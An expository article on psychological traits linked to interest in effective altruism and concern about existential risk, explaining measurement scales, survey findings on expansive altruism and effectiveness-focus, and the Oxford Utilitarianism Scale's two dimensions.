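# Psychological traits that predict concern about existential risk and commitment to effective altruism

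## The three outcomes and how traits are measured

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reason to do the most good with given resources. People who identify with it, or "EAs", pay for malaria nets and campaign for farm animals, and some work to prevent human extinction, including from artificial intelligence (AI). Psychologists have tried to find out which traits draw people to the movement and which go with concern about human extinction.

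The findings affect how to interpret the movement's forecasts. Suppose two groups of a hundred people read the same papers on AI and question the same experts. One group consists of people who are unusually altruistic and love hard thinking, and the other is a random sample of the population. Each person then estimates the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. If the groups' average estimates differ, a community that recruits for these traits would sound either more or less alarmed than the public, even with identical evidence. If the averages are the same, any difference between the community and the public must have another cause, such as the arguments its members have read or the people they spend time with.

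### Effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism

Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, date the effective altruism (EA) movement to around 2010. Seventeen people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, chose the name in December 2011, when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, divides effective altruism into an intellectual part, finding out which uses of limited resources do the most good, and a practical part, acting on the answer. "Good" here provisionally means well-being, with everyone's counting equally. The definition doesn't include a duty to give away a fixed share of income or specify which problem the money should go to, so a committed EA may never think about AI.

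An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. A world tyranny that never ended could qualify even if humanity survived. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early.

Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority. MacAskill proposed the word in 2017, and in *'Longtermism'* he reserves "strong longtermism" for the view that the far future is *the* key priority. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* page lists three ideas behind the view: future people matter morally, there could be very many of them, and actions today can affect how good or bad the future is. Longtermism does not imply that a catastrophe is likely. Psychologists also use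 "longtermist" more loosely, for anyone who scores high on a questionnaire of such beliefs.

### Badness, priority and probability

"Concern about existential risk" can refer to three outcomes, and a study usually measures only one or two of them. Badness is how terrible a person thinks a catastrophe would be. Priority is what the person wants to work on or fund. Probability is how likely the person thinks the catastrophe is. A person's catastrophe estimate is the probability they give for AI causing extinction or a comparable disaster.

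A person can easily score high on one of the three outcomes and low on another. A philosopher may think extinction would be worse than any other event, because it would prevent all future generations from existing, but put the chance of AI causing it at one in a thousand. She sees nothing useful to do about such an unlikely danger, so she spends her career on malaria. A programmer with two small children may give future generations no special weight, put the chance at one in five within his children's lifetime, and leave his job for AI safety research. She scores high only on badness, while he scores high on likelihood and priority but doesn't share her view of the stakes. More generally, MacAskill argues in *'Longtermism'* that a person who thinks extinction is likely this century has reason to work against it for the sake of people now alive, and that a person devoted to the far future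 may prefer to work on political institutions or economic growth.

Evidence about one outcome does not carry over to another. For example, someone who counts only the 8 billion people now alive and puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent expects a loss of 800 million lives. Someone who counts 800 billion present and future lives expects the same loss if they put the chance at 0.1 percent. Both might rank AI equally high as a cause, though their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ a hundredfold. A trait that widens moral concern could therefore raise the priority people give to AI without changing their probability estimates.

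Altruistic people might give higher estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, even though altruism is not itself evidence about what AI systems will do. For instance, they might dread a catastrophe more and therefore come to think it more likely. People who enjoy long arguments might also find those for AI risk more persuasive than others do. These are guesses, and testing them requires asking people how probable they think a catastrophe is. A survey question such as "How worried are you about AI?" is not a substitute, since people may be worried because they think a catastrophe is likely, because they think it would be terrible, or because they are anxious by temperament.

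### From answers to a trait score

Psychologists infer altruism or open-mindedness from answers to many specific questions, because asking people directly works badly. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a study of utilitarian thinking, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argue that people often have no insight into the principles behind their moral judgments, and may like a principle in the abstract but reject it when they see what it requires. They also treat moral tendencies as matters of degree, so a useful measure has to show how strong each tendency is.

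Researchers usually measure a trait with a scale, which is a list of short statements that respondents rate, say from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". Agreeing with some statements indicates less of the trait, so researchers reverse those answers before averaging. Suppose a respondent answers 4 and 5 to two statements in favour of helping strangers and 2 to a statement against it. The 2 becomes 6 − 2 = 4, and the trait score is (4 + 5 + 4) / 3, or about 4.3. The answer to any single statement can be distorted, for example because one reader misunderstands a word or another is thinking of a particular beggar. Boateng, Neilands and colleagues (2018), in *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, recommend using several statements because together they let researchers account for that kind of error.

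Reliability is the consistency of the resulting score. Researchers can give the same people the test again some weeks later. More often they compute Cronbach's alpha from a single sitting. Alpha depends on the number of items, *k*, and on their average correlation with one another, *r̄*, where a correlation is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two sets of scores move together. For standardized answers the formula is

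α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄).

A scale of ten items with an average inter-item correlation of 0.3 has a reliability (alpha) of 0.81, while a scale of three such items has only 0.56. Low reliability lowers every observed correlation that involves the scale. If two traits truly correlate at 0.50, but their measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, a study will tend to find a correlation of about 0.32. This effect matters most for outcomes that a survey measures with a single question.

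To check whether a scale measures one thing, which alpha cannot establish, researchers use factor analysis. It looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that could have produced the correlations among the items. For example, a scale might have six statements, three about enjoying company and three about keeping a tidy desk. If the statements correlate at 0.6 within each trio and hardly at all between the trios, two factors account for the correlations. A single average would then hide a real difference, since a tidy recluse and a messy party-goer would both score near the middle. Because the calculation only groups the items, researchers have to name the factors themselves, and they can choose poor names.

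### Three measures of thinking

Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. A typical statement is "I prefer complex to simple problems" (*Need for Cognition*, UBC Sauder School of Business). For the original scale, the psychologists Cacioppo and Petty wrote 45 statements and kept the 34 that separated university faculty from assembly-line workers, according to *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018). Comparing groups that ought to differ is a standard way to check a scale's validity, or whether it measures what its makers intended. But because of the groups chosen here, the scale may also partly measure schooling and social class. The later 18-item version usually has a reliability between 0.80 and 0.90.

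Cognitive reflection is success at overriding a tempting wrong answer, which people demonstrate by solving problems. The best-known problem comes from *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005). A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.00, only 90 cents more than the ball. The right answer is 5 cents, with the bat at $1.05. Frederick's test has three such problems, so scores run from 0 to 3.

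Actively open-minded thinking is a self-reported willingness to consider evidence against one's own view and change one's mind. Agreeing that "People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong" raises the score, and agreeing that "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" lowers it. Both statements come from UBC Sauder's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, which cautions that the scale measures beliefs about good thinking, not thinking itself. Stanovich and Toplak's *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (2023) reviews a series of experiments in which high scorers were no less inclined than low scorers to favour their own side of an argument. High scorers therefore may not weigh the case for AI catastrophe more even-handedly than anyone else.

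Wording can also inflate a correlation. Several older open-mindedness items asked about revising one's "beliefs", and Stanovich and Toplak suspect that religious respondents thought of their faith while secular ones thought of something trivial. When another team replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief shrank from −0.42 to −0.20. Similarly, if a trait scale and an outcome scale in research on effective altruism contain nearly the same statement, for instance about helping distant strangers, the two will correlate, but the correlation will explain very little.

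In *Types of Analytic Thinkers* (2026), Svedholm-Häkkinen advises against pooling the three measures into one score for "analytic thinking" because some people scored high on need for cognition and open-mindedness but not on reflection, while others showed the reverse pattern.

### Reading r and d

Most findings about these traits are correlations, *r*, or standardized differences, *d*. To calculate *r* for five people with trait scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and outcome scores of 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, we first find the average of each set, which is 3. We then multiply each person's difference from the trait average by their difference from the outcome average, and the products add up to 8. The squared differences add up to 10 for each set, so *r* is 8 / √(10 × 10), or 0.8.

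The 34-item and 18-item versions of the need for cognition scale correlate at 0.95, so they are close to interchangeable. Correlations between personality and attitudes are mostly far smaller. If scores follow a bell curve and *r* is 0.1, 53 percent of the people in the upper half on the trait are also in the upper half on the outcome, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. The share rises to 60 percent at 0.3 and 67 percent at 0.5.

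The standard deviation measures spread, and on a bell curve about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. An *r* of 0.3 also means that people one standard deviation above average on the trait will be, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average on the outcome. If catastrophe estimates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that would be 6 points. The same reasoning underlies indirect selection, in which choosing a group's members for one characteristic shifts the group's average on another that correlates with it.

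Studies that compare two groups report *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If EAs average 5.5 on a seven-point scale, the public averages 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1.25 in both groups, *d* is 0.8. Psychologists would call that large, yet about one EA in five would score below the public's average. With two groups of equal size, *d* converts to a correlation by the formula *r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4), so a *d* of 0.8 corresponds to an *r* of 0.37.

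### Who is in the sample, and how they got there

The size of a correlation depends on the sample. Range restriction weakens a correlation when everyone in the sample scores high, or everyone scores low, on one of the variables. Suppose a trait and an outcome correlate at 0.50 in the whole population. Among people in the top half on the trait, the correlation falls to about 0.33, and among the top tenth to about 0.23, even though the underlying relation is the same. Many of Frederick's respondents came from selective colleges, so even his lowest and highest scorers were more alike than such groups in the general population would be. He thought his comparisons probably understated the true differences for this reason.

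Surveys of EAs have the same problem. If nearly all members enjoy hard thinking, need for cognition may barely predict which of them work on AI, even if it strongly affects who joins. A null result among members is therefore weak evidence about people outside the movement.

Comparisons between members and the public have a different weakness, which is that they don't show why EAs score higher on a trait. People with the trait may have been more likely to join (selection), or members may have acquired it after joining (socialization). Schubert and Caviola discuss both as strategies for the movement, which can look for people already inclined toward its ideas or try to change people's values by argument. They think arguments may work on people who already lean that way, so the two probably mix in practice.

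Socialization affects some measures more than others. A community that praises changing one's mind teaches its members which answers score high on an open-mindedness questionnaire, whether or not they reason any differently. The bat-and-ball problem is easy for anyone who has read about it in a blog post. Enjoyment of thinking is probably harder to pick up from friends, and Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues describe it as a stable personality trait.

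Only selection matters to the organiser with two groups to fill, because she picks people by traits they already have. The most useful studies for her therefore test people who have never heard of effective altruism, or follow people from before they join. A single survey of current members can't show whether selection explains their traits or their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. A high average estimate could come from the kind of person who joins, from people who joined because they already expected a catastrophe, or from what members read and heard after joining.

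## Expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus as predictors of interest in effective altruism

Some people like effective altruism when they first read about it, while others find it cold or strange. Schubert and Caviola, with David Althaus and Joshua Lewis, used these first reactions to look for traits that draw people to the movement. They surveyed the public and students as well as effective altruists, so most of their results don't depend on what members learn after joining.

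The team settled on two traits. Expansive altruism is the willingness to spend one's own money or time helping others, including distant people who stir little emotion. Effectiveness-focus is the willingness to choose the option that does the most good, even when the trade-off feels uncomfortable. Later researchers collectively call the two questionnaires that measure these traits the Effective Altruism Interest Scale.

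### Building the scales

The closest existing questionnaire was the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which the team thought too extreme because it measures complete impartiality, extreme self-sacrifice and willingness to harm one person to save several. A committed effective altruist can give away a tenth of their income, still put their family first and refuse to harm anyone.

The team wrote more than 100 statements about helping effectively and related moral questions. They dropped those that didn't predict how people reacted to effective altruism, such as whether they agreed with its principles or were willing to change careers for it. They then surveyed more Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and ran a factor analysis without deciding in advance how many factors to look for. They found two factors and kept six statements for each. Respondents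 rate every statement from 1 to 7.

Four of the expansive altruism statements are about giving things up. Three concern using a significant amount of one's money or time to improve the world, making sacrifices for strangers one will never meet, and changing careers to help people in need, and the fourth concerns whether people in rich countries should donate a substantial part of their income. The other two are about whose well-being matters: that we should put a lot of emphasis on the well-being of people living thousands of years from now, and that suffering matters about equally whatever the species. In these surveys, generosity and breadth of concern were correlated closely enough to form one factor, although a person could give a great deal but only to neighbours.

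For effectiveness-focus, respondents imagine that they have limited time or money and must choose between options that all do some good. They then rate statements, for example that helping one person is less valuable than helping two, that one should follow evidence over an emotional preference, and that one should usually help the larger group "even if it seems unfair". The scale's last statement is that it would be *wrong* to do some good when another option would do much more. The team chose this harsh wording because a large majority of people favour effectiveness until they see the trade-offs.

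Both scales averaged 4.4 among Americans, just above the neutral midpoint, with standard deviations of 1.1. Their reliabilities (alpha) were 0.80 and 0.83. With six statements per scale, this implies an average correlation of 0.40 to 0.45 between statements on the same scale. The two total scores correlated at only 0.23, or about 0.28 after correcting for measurement error.

Because the link is so weak, few people score high on both traits. Only 14 percent of 534 Americans averaged 5 or more on both scales. The share would have been about 10 percent if the traits were unrelated and about 30 percent if they were perfectly correlated. It wasn't obvious in advance that the two preferences would be nearly independent in the population, although one reader objected, with some justification, that it is unsurprising that effective altruists like altruism and effectiveness.

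### What the scores predicted

In one survey, 259 Americans read a short summary of effective altruism and said what they thought of it. The team also asked the same questions of 96 undergraduates at New York University (NYU), most of whom studied business or economics. Sixty-nine percent of the students had never heard of effective altruism, and hardly any of the rest could explain it. The table shows the correlation between each scale and each response.

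| Response to the summary | Expansive altruism, US adults | Effectiveness-focus, US adults | Expansive altruism, NYU | Effectiveness-focus, NYU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the ideas | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Wants to learn more | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Would sign up for a newsletter | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Would read a book about it | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Would consider donating 10% of income | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
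| Open to changing career | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

With only 96 students, a correlation below about 0.2 is hard to distinguish from chance. Still, in both samples, people who score higher on either trait tend to like the ideas more, while willingness to act on them is linked mainly to expansive altruism. The correlations above imply that the two scores together account for about 29 percent of the variance in agreement in the US sample.

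The 96 students also answered questions on actively open-minded thinking. Their scores correlated with effectiveness-focus (0.24) but not with expansive altruism. Of the six responses in the table, the scores predicted only openness to changing career (0.30). The team suggested that attitudes to evidence matter less when people first encounter effective altruism than later, when they decide which causes to support.

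The two traits differ more clearly in the giving tasks. When the 259 Americans said how they would divide some money between themselves, their favourite charity and a highly effective one, expansive altruism predicted how much they gave away (0.34), but effectiveness-focus did not (0.09). Both predicted the fraction that went to the effective charity. In tasks where participants chose only how to help others, not how much to give, effectiveness-focus predicted helping many unnamed victims over one identified person (0.29), giving everything to the better charity instead of splitting the donation (0.25), and accepting a gamble with a higher expected number of lives saved (0.16). The corresponding correlations for expansive altruism were all within 0.05 of zero. If both scales merely measured a general wish to look good, they would not have predicted such different choices.

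Stated interest is a poor guide to action, though. In April 2022 Caviola and two colleagues ran a larger survey of 938 NYU students from all subjects. After reading an introduction to effective altruism, 63 percent said they could imagine donating a tenth of their income, a figure the researchers called implausible. Some 27 percent said they were interested in a newsletter about the movement, but only 2.3 percent clicked the link to subscribe, and the newsletter gained two subscribers with NYU addresses in that period. The students could also donate their $20 payment for the survey to GiveWell, which recommends effective charities. Expansive altruism predicted that choice only weakly (0.11), and effectiveness-focus did not predict it at all. The scales therefore predict sympathy for effective altruism fairly well, but their link to behaviour that requires a sacrifice looks much weaker.

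### Statements selected for prediction

The most serious technical objection concerns the statements that the team dropped. A questionnaire is supposed to measure a trait, and researchers then test what the trait predicts. If they keep only the statements that predict an outcome, the questionnaire will predict that outcome partly because of how they selected the statements. A critic who reanalysed the team's data found statistical signs of this, and found that the two-factor model fitted worse when the factors and outcomes were modelled together.

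The objection covers two problems, the first of which is chance. Among 100 statements, some will correlate with the outcome in one sample by luck, and a scale made from those statements will predict less well in the next sample. Testing the scale on new participants, such as the 938 students, solves this problem. The students' agreement with effective altruism correlated with expansive altruism at 0.29, close to the 0.32 among US adults, but with effectiveness-focus at 0.34, down from 0.49. The correlation between expansive altruism and wanting to learn more fell from 0.47 to 0.30. Together the two scores accounted for about 16 percent of the variance in agreement, roughly half as much as in the first sample. The students also read a different text and came from a narrower population, which may explain part of the drop, but 16 percent is probably the safer estimate.

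The other problem is that some of the statements used to measure the traits overlap with the outcomes, which testing new participants doesn't fix. One expansive altruism statement says that the respondent would change careers to help people in need, and one outcome is openness to changing careers. This may be why that correlation is the highest in its column. Likewise, effectiveness-focus correlated at 0.40 with judging ineffective donations to be wrong, and one effectiveness-focus statement says nearly the same thing. The correlations with less similar outcomes, such as choosing between charities, are better evidence about the traits.

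All twelve statements are also worded so that agreement raises the score. Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, so they will score high on both scales and also report agreement with effective altruism. The team acknowledged that this may have raised the averages. It would also have raised most of the correlations, including the 0.23 between the scales, so the two traits may be more independent than they appear.

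In response to the general worry, the team said they wanted statements that predict who will find effective altruism appealing, and never meant them to define it. That is reasonable for a recruiter who wants a screening tool, but less helpful for someone who wants to know *why* people find the movement appealing.

The critic proposed testing other people's measures of similar traits, which nobody had picked for their link to effective altruism. The Kagan and Fitz survey comes close to this. In it, 530 Americans read an introduction to effective altruism and then rated seven statements, such as "I support the Effective Altruism movement". They also divided $100 between a deworming charity, the Make-A-Wish Foundation, a local high school choir and themselves. They then completed established questionnaires on empathy, moral values, personality and other traits.

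Two of the predictors resemble expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus. People with more empathy supported effective altruism more, and so did "maximizers", who look for the best option instead of settling for one that is good enough. In the other team's US sample, expansive altruism correlated with empathic concern at 0.48, while effectiveness-focus did not correlate with it at all. Both projects therefore found a caring trait and an optimizing trait, although they started from different questionnaires. Neither project's findings fit the stereotype that EAs suppress their feelings in favour of calculation.

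The survey also has weaknesses. Kagan and Fitz's best model explained 41 percent of the variance in support, but they measured many things, including people's beliefs about charity and social norms, so the figure needn't reflect personality alone. The seven support statements have a reliability of 0.92, which implies an average correlation of 0.62 between them, so they measure nearly the same thing. A reviewer also wondered how the researchers had recruited the sample, whether the $100 was real, and whether reading a favourable text first had led people to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The last doubt applies equally to the surveys by Caviola's colleagues.

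Gender differences in support varied across the studies. Women were more supportive than men in the Kagan and Fitz data, even after the researchers controlled for generosity. They were slightly less supportive in Caviola's US sample (−0.18), and there was no difference in the survey of 938 students. Men scored higher on effectiveness-focus in all three non-EA samples, and women scored slightly higher on expansive altruism in the two larger ones.

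More educated Americans scored lower on expansive altruism (−0.18), even among people of the same age. This surprised the team because most EAs are highly educated. The statements about changing careers and about animals accounted for most of the effect. People who have spent years training for a career may be reluctant to leave it. The team thought the result might also be peculiar to workers on Mechanical Turk.

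### Did members have these traits before they joined?

The team also recruited 226 EAs through social media. These EAs scored far above the public on both scales, with a larger difference for effectiveness-focus (*d* of about 1.65) than for expansive altruism (*d* of about 1.2). The table compares them with the other groups that took both scales.

| Group | People | Expansive altruism | Effectiveness-focus | 5 or more on both | 6 or more on both |
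|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, Mechanical Turk | 534 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 14% | 3% |
| NYU, mostly business and economics | 96 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 6% | 2% |
| NYU, all subjects | 938 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 12% | 2% |
| Stanford class on human extinction | 27 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4% | 0% |
| Applicants to a Dutch EA course | 110 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 51% | 15% |
| EAs | 226 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 81% | 33% |

Among the 226, those who identified more strongly with effective altruism scored higher on expansive altruism (0.37) and effectiveness-focus (0.35). Schubert and Caviola count this as external evidence that the scales measure what they should. A later peer-reviewed study, *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026), compared EAs, kidney donors and the general public. Its 119 EAs again outscored the public on both scales.

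Both results compare members with the public, so neither shows that the members scored high before they joined. Several readers raised this point, and one suspected they would have rejected many of the statements before getting involved. Another member said that seven years earlier, their concern had not extended far beyond people close to them. It widened after they saw the photograph of Alan Kurdi, the Syrian boy who drowned and washed up on a Turkish beach, and they came across effective altruism only later, in 2021.

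The team answered that the traits very probably predict who joins effective altruism, since they predict interest among people who have never heard of it, but that being part of the movement plausibly raises scores further. A reader suggested surveying people at the start of an introductory course and again a year later, and the team agreed that this would be informative.

In the survey of 938 students, the 7.4 percent who could explain what effective altruism was scored no higher than the others on expansive altruism or effectiveness-focus. This is weak evidence that knowing the ideas doesn't by itself produce the attitudes, although belonging to a group of people who hold them still could.

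The Dutch applicants' answers are more revealing. EA Netherlands, a national group, added the statements to the application form for its introductory course. The 110 applicants already scored as high as established EAs on expansive altruism, averaging 5.6, but they averaged 5.2 on effectiveness-focus, exactly halfway between the US public and EAs. This is the pattern to expect if people arrive altruistic and learn to put effectiveness first, or if those who don't care for effectiveness gradually leave. It suggests that an organiser who recruits altruistic people might have to wait for some of the effectiveness-focus.

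An application form is a poor place to ask these questions. The team had warned that anyone competing for a place could easily game the scales, because it is obvious which answers look good. They were especially worried about expansive altruism, because a scrupulous person who doubts they would make large sacrifices will score lower than someone with a flattering view of themselves. They recommended performance tests for such settings. The Dutch scores may therefore be too high, most of all for altruism, where an applicant can guess the desired answer without knowing the movement.

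### Concern about extinction

None of the results so far shows that these traits lead people to worry about existential risk. For example, the summary Kagan and Fitz used compared a $40,000 guide dog with a $20 operation that prevents blindness, and a person can find that comparison persuasive without thinking about AI.

Of the 226 EAs, 48 percent considered existential risk or longtermism the most important cause, and 34 percent chose global poverty. The longtermists averaged higher than the poverty group on both expansive altruism (5.9 against 5.3) and effectiveness-focus (6.2 against 5.8). These differences are medium-sized (*d* of about 0.7 and 0.5), even though nearly everyone in the sample scored high.

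But one of the six expansive altruism statements is about people living thousands of years from now, and agreeing with it is close to being a longtermist. If the two groups differed by 2 points on that statement, it alone would add 0.33 points (2 / 6) to the difference in their average scores, more than half of the observed 0.6. The other five statements would then differ by only 0.32 points on average. To produce the entire difference, the groups would have to be 3.6 points apart on that one statement (for instance, 7 against 3.4), which seems unlikely for people in the same movement. So longtermists probably scored somewhat higher on the other statements too, but perhaps by only half as much as the published averages suggest.

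This overlap can't explain the difference in effectiveness-focus, because no statement on that scale mentions the future. Part of that difference may arise because longtermists identified more strongly with effective altruism (4.2 against 3.8 on a five-point scale), and people who identify more strongly score higher on both scales. Based on the correlations above, this would account for about 0.1 of the 0.4-point difference in effectiveness-focus, and about as much of the difference in expansive altruism. The rest could reflect a real link between caring about numbers and choosing a cause with an enormous number of potential beneficiaries. It could equally be that longtermists have heard more arguments about numbers.

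An informal check at Stanford points the other way. A teaching assistant gave both scales to first-year students in a class called "Preventing Human Extinction" and analysed the answers of 27 of them, an exercise the assistant described as quick and dirty. The students averaged 4.2 and 4.3, about the same as the public. Only one scored above 5 on both scales, but the count excluded scores of exactly 5, so the share is slightly too low for comparison with the other groups. With so few students, the averages are uncertain by about 0.4 points either way, but even the upper end is far below the EA averages. If these students took the class because the subject interested them, people can be interested in extinction without being unusually altruistic or focused on effectiveness. However, some may only have needed a class that fitted their timetable.

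Participants in the survey of 938 NYU students read a short text saying that one estimate puts existential risk this century at 1 in 6, and that reducing it may be a key moral priority. Agreement with this argument correlated with expansive altruism at 0.28 and with effectiveness-focus at 0.17. Since the text combined a claim about probability with one about priority, these correlations don't show which claim the altruistic students found more convincing.

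The 8.8 percent of students classed as most sympathetic to effective altruism scored at least 5 on both scales, which measured agreement with its ideas and interest in learning more. Converted from the published correlations, these students were about 0.7 standard deviations above the others in agreeing with the existential risk argument and about 0.6 above them in calling such risks a global priority. They were only about 0.3 above them in how plausible they found the argument that uncontrolled AI could cause extinction this century and that its safety should therefore be a priority. This suggests that sympathy for effective altruism was more closely associated with ranking extinction as an important problem than with accepting the case about AI. The students answered before ChatGPT existed, and a general tendency to agree could have produced part of all three differences.

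The students also estimated the probability that humanity would go extinct this century. The median was 15 percent, close to the 1 in 6 figure they had just read, which may have influenced their answers. About half put the probability at 10 percent or more, and 48 percent of that group still did not consider reducing existential risk a global priority.

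## Two kinds of utilitarian judgment

Caviola also helped to write the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, the questionnaire that his later team found too extreme. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is always the one that produces the most well-being overall, with everyone's well-being counting equally. Utilitarians therefore have reason to dread human extinction, and a good measure of utilitarian thinking might identify people who judge it exceptionally bad, but for more than a decade the standard measure identified rather different people.

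### Trolley problems and psychopathy

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to save them is to push a stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people think pushing him would be wrong. A strict utilitarian has to disagree, because one death is better than five. Psychologists gave people several such dilemmas and, for each one, counted willingness to sacrifice one person as a utilitarian judgment. Kahane and colleagues point out that philosophers originally devised trolley cases to work out questions within rule-based ethics. Still, the cases do force a choice between saving more lives and obeying a rule against killing.

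According to the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, the thought of pushing the man triggers a quick emotional reaction against doing it. The theory holds that people who refuse to push are following this reaction, while utilitarians, who agree to push, override it through slower, more effortful reasoning about the number of lives.

*Cold or calculating?* (Wiech, Kahane and colleagues, 2013) reviews the evidence for this account. In brain scans, areas involved in deliberation were more active when people gave utilitarian answers to difficult dilemmas. A second mental task slowed utilitarian answers but not others, as one would expect if only utilitarian answers took effort. People with a higher need for cognition also gave more utilitarian answers.

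Other findings were harder to reconcile with this picture. In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) gave 194 Americans four dilemmas and a psychopathy questionnaire. Such questionnaires measure callous and manipulative attitudes in ordinary people, for instance whether they care about those who lose out in life. People with higher psychopathy scores tended to endorse more of the sacrifices (*r* = 0.29). People who endorsed more sacrifices also tended to be more lenient about business misconduct that does nothing for the greater good, such as an executive padding his expense account (*r* = 0.25).

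Patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobe involved in social emotion also choose the sacrifice more often. They decide faster than healthy people and show weaker physical signs of emotion, so they don't seem to be overriding an emotional reaction.

A person can agree to push one man to his death to save five without caring about the five. Someone who isn't much bothered by harming others can still reason that five lives outweigh one. This is probably why callous people tend to agree, even though the people most devoted to everyone's welfare are unlikely to be the most callous. Like a utilitarian, an egoist weighs costs and benefits and treats moral rules as conventions, but he counts only his own good.

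### Building a scale with two halves

Kahane's team argued that utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality in two separate ways. The first, impartial beneficence, is giving everyone's welfare equal weight and accepting large sacrifices for it. The second, instrumental harm, is accepting harm to some people to benefit a larger number. The team argued that trolley problems capture only instrumental harm.

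The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures each part separately, with answers from 1 to 7. The five statements on impartial beneficence include these:

- We should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed.
- It is wrong to keep money we don't really need if we could donate it to effective causes.
- People should not favour the well-being of those who are physically or emotionally close to them.

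The four statements on instrumental harm include these:

- It is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.
- A short period of political oppression is acceptable if nothing else would secure people's happiness.

To write the scale, the team searched the psychological and philosophical literature and drew up 94 statements. Eleven moral philosophers, including the utilitarian Peter Singer and several opponents of utilitarianism, reviewed them. The team kept 77, had 960 Americans rate them, and used factor analysis to sort them into groups. They dropped a group about lying and promises because few people of any moral outlook think lying is always wrong. They also dropped a group about traditional morality because many people who reject traditional rules on sex or punishment aren't utilitarians. Unlike the Effective Altruism Interest Scale, this scale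 wasn't built from statements chosen for their ability to predict an outcome, so its correlations with other traits are less circular.

A new sample of 282 Americans then took the nine-statement version, and the two scores mostly worked as intended. Instrumental harm predicted tolerance of trolley-style sacrifices (0.32) but not answers to dilemmas about giving up one's own or one's country's interests for the greater good (0.07). Impartial beneficence predicted those answers well (0.50) but, surprisingly, also predicted tolerance of trolley-style sacrifices (0.21).

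The main finding was that the two halves of utilitarianism are nearly unrelated in the public. People who would push the man off the bridge are only slightly more likely than others to be willing to give a stranger a kidney. The two halves correlated at 0.04 in the sample of 960 and at 0.14 in the sample of 282. By one count, 50 of the 282 people were on the high side of both, compared with about 40 if the two were independent.

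Among 81 moral philosophers, more than half of them graduate students, the correlation was 0.75. Recruitment probably raised this figure, because sampling from both extremes inflates a correlation. The team deliberately wrote both to utilitarian-leaning groups, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, and to groups opposed to utilitarianism, such as a conservative Catholic bioethics centre.

Even so, the difference from the public is too large to dismiss. Philosophers may learn arguments that connect the two halves, or philosophy may attract people who already accept or reject both. If the link came from years of argument, it should be stronger among senior philosophers, but it was only slightly stronger among those at postdoctoral level or above (0.78) than among graduate students (0.74). This fits the second explanation somewhat better, although students could also learn the arguments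 in their first ethics course.

### The people who score high on each half

The 282 Americans also completed measures of personality and attitudes. With a sample of this size, correlations between about −0.12 and 0.12 are hard to distinguish from chance.

| Measure | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Identification with all humanity | 0.33 | −0.19 |
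| Protecting the environment for future people | 0.14 | −0.21 |
| Share of a $100 bonus they would donate (hypothetical) | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Psychopathy | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Religiosity | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Need for cognition | 0.06 | −0.03 |

(The paper's text and its table give opposite signs for psychopathy with impartial beneficence and for religiosity with instrumental harm. The signs here are the ones consistent with its results for the scale as a whole.)

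Empathic concern is warmth and sympathy toward people in trouble. Identification with all humanity is how close a person feels to people all over the world, after allowing for how close they feel to their own community and country. People higher in either trait tend to endorse impartial beneficence more and instrumental harm less. Combining all nine statements into a single "utilitarianism" score would largely hide this pattern. For example, identification with all humanity correlates at only 0.13 with the combined score.

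The psychopathy result resolves the trolley puzzle. Callous people are more willing to accept harm for a greater good, but they are no more likely than others to think they owe anything to strangers.

Religious respondents agreed slightly more than others that we should make sacrifices for strangers, as many religions teach. This may be surprising, since churches have often opposed utilitarianism. Religious respondents did strongly reject the discarded statements about breaking with traditional morality (−0.48).

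### Do utilitarians think harder?

The need for cognition row fits the dual-process account least well. If utilitarian views came from a habit of effortful thinking, people who enjoy such thinking should hold them more often, but need for cognition didn't predict scores on either half of the scale. It also didn't predict answers to the trolley-style dilemmas in the same sample (−0.04), although earlier studies had reported such a link.

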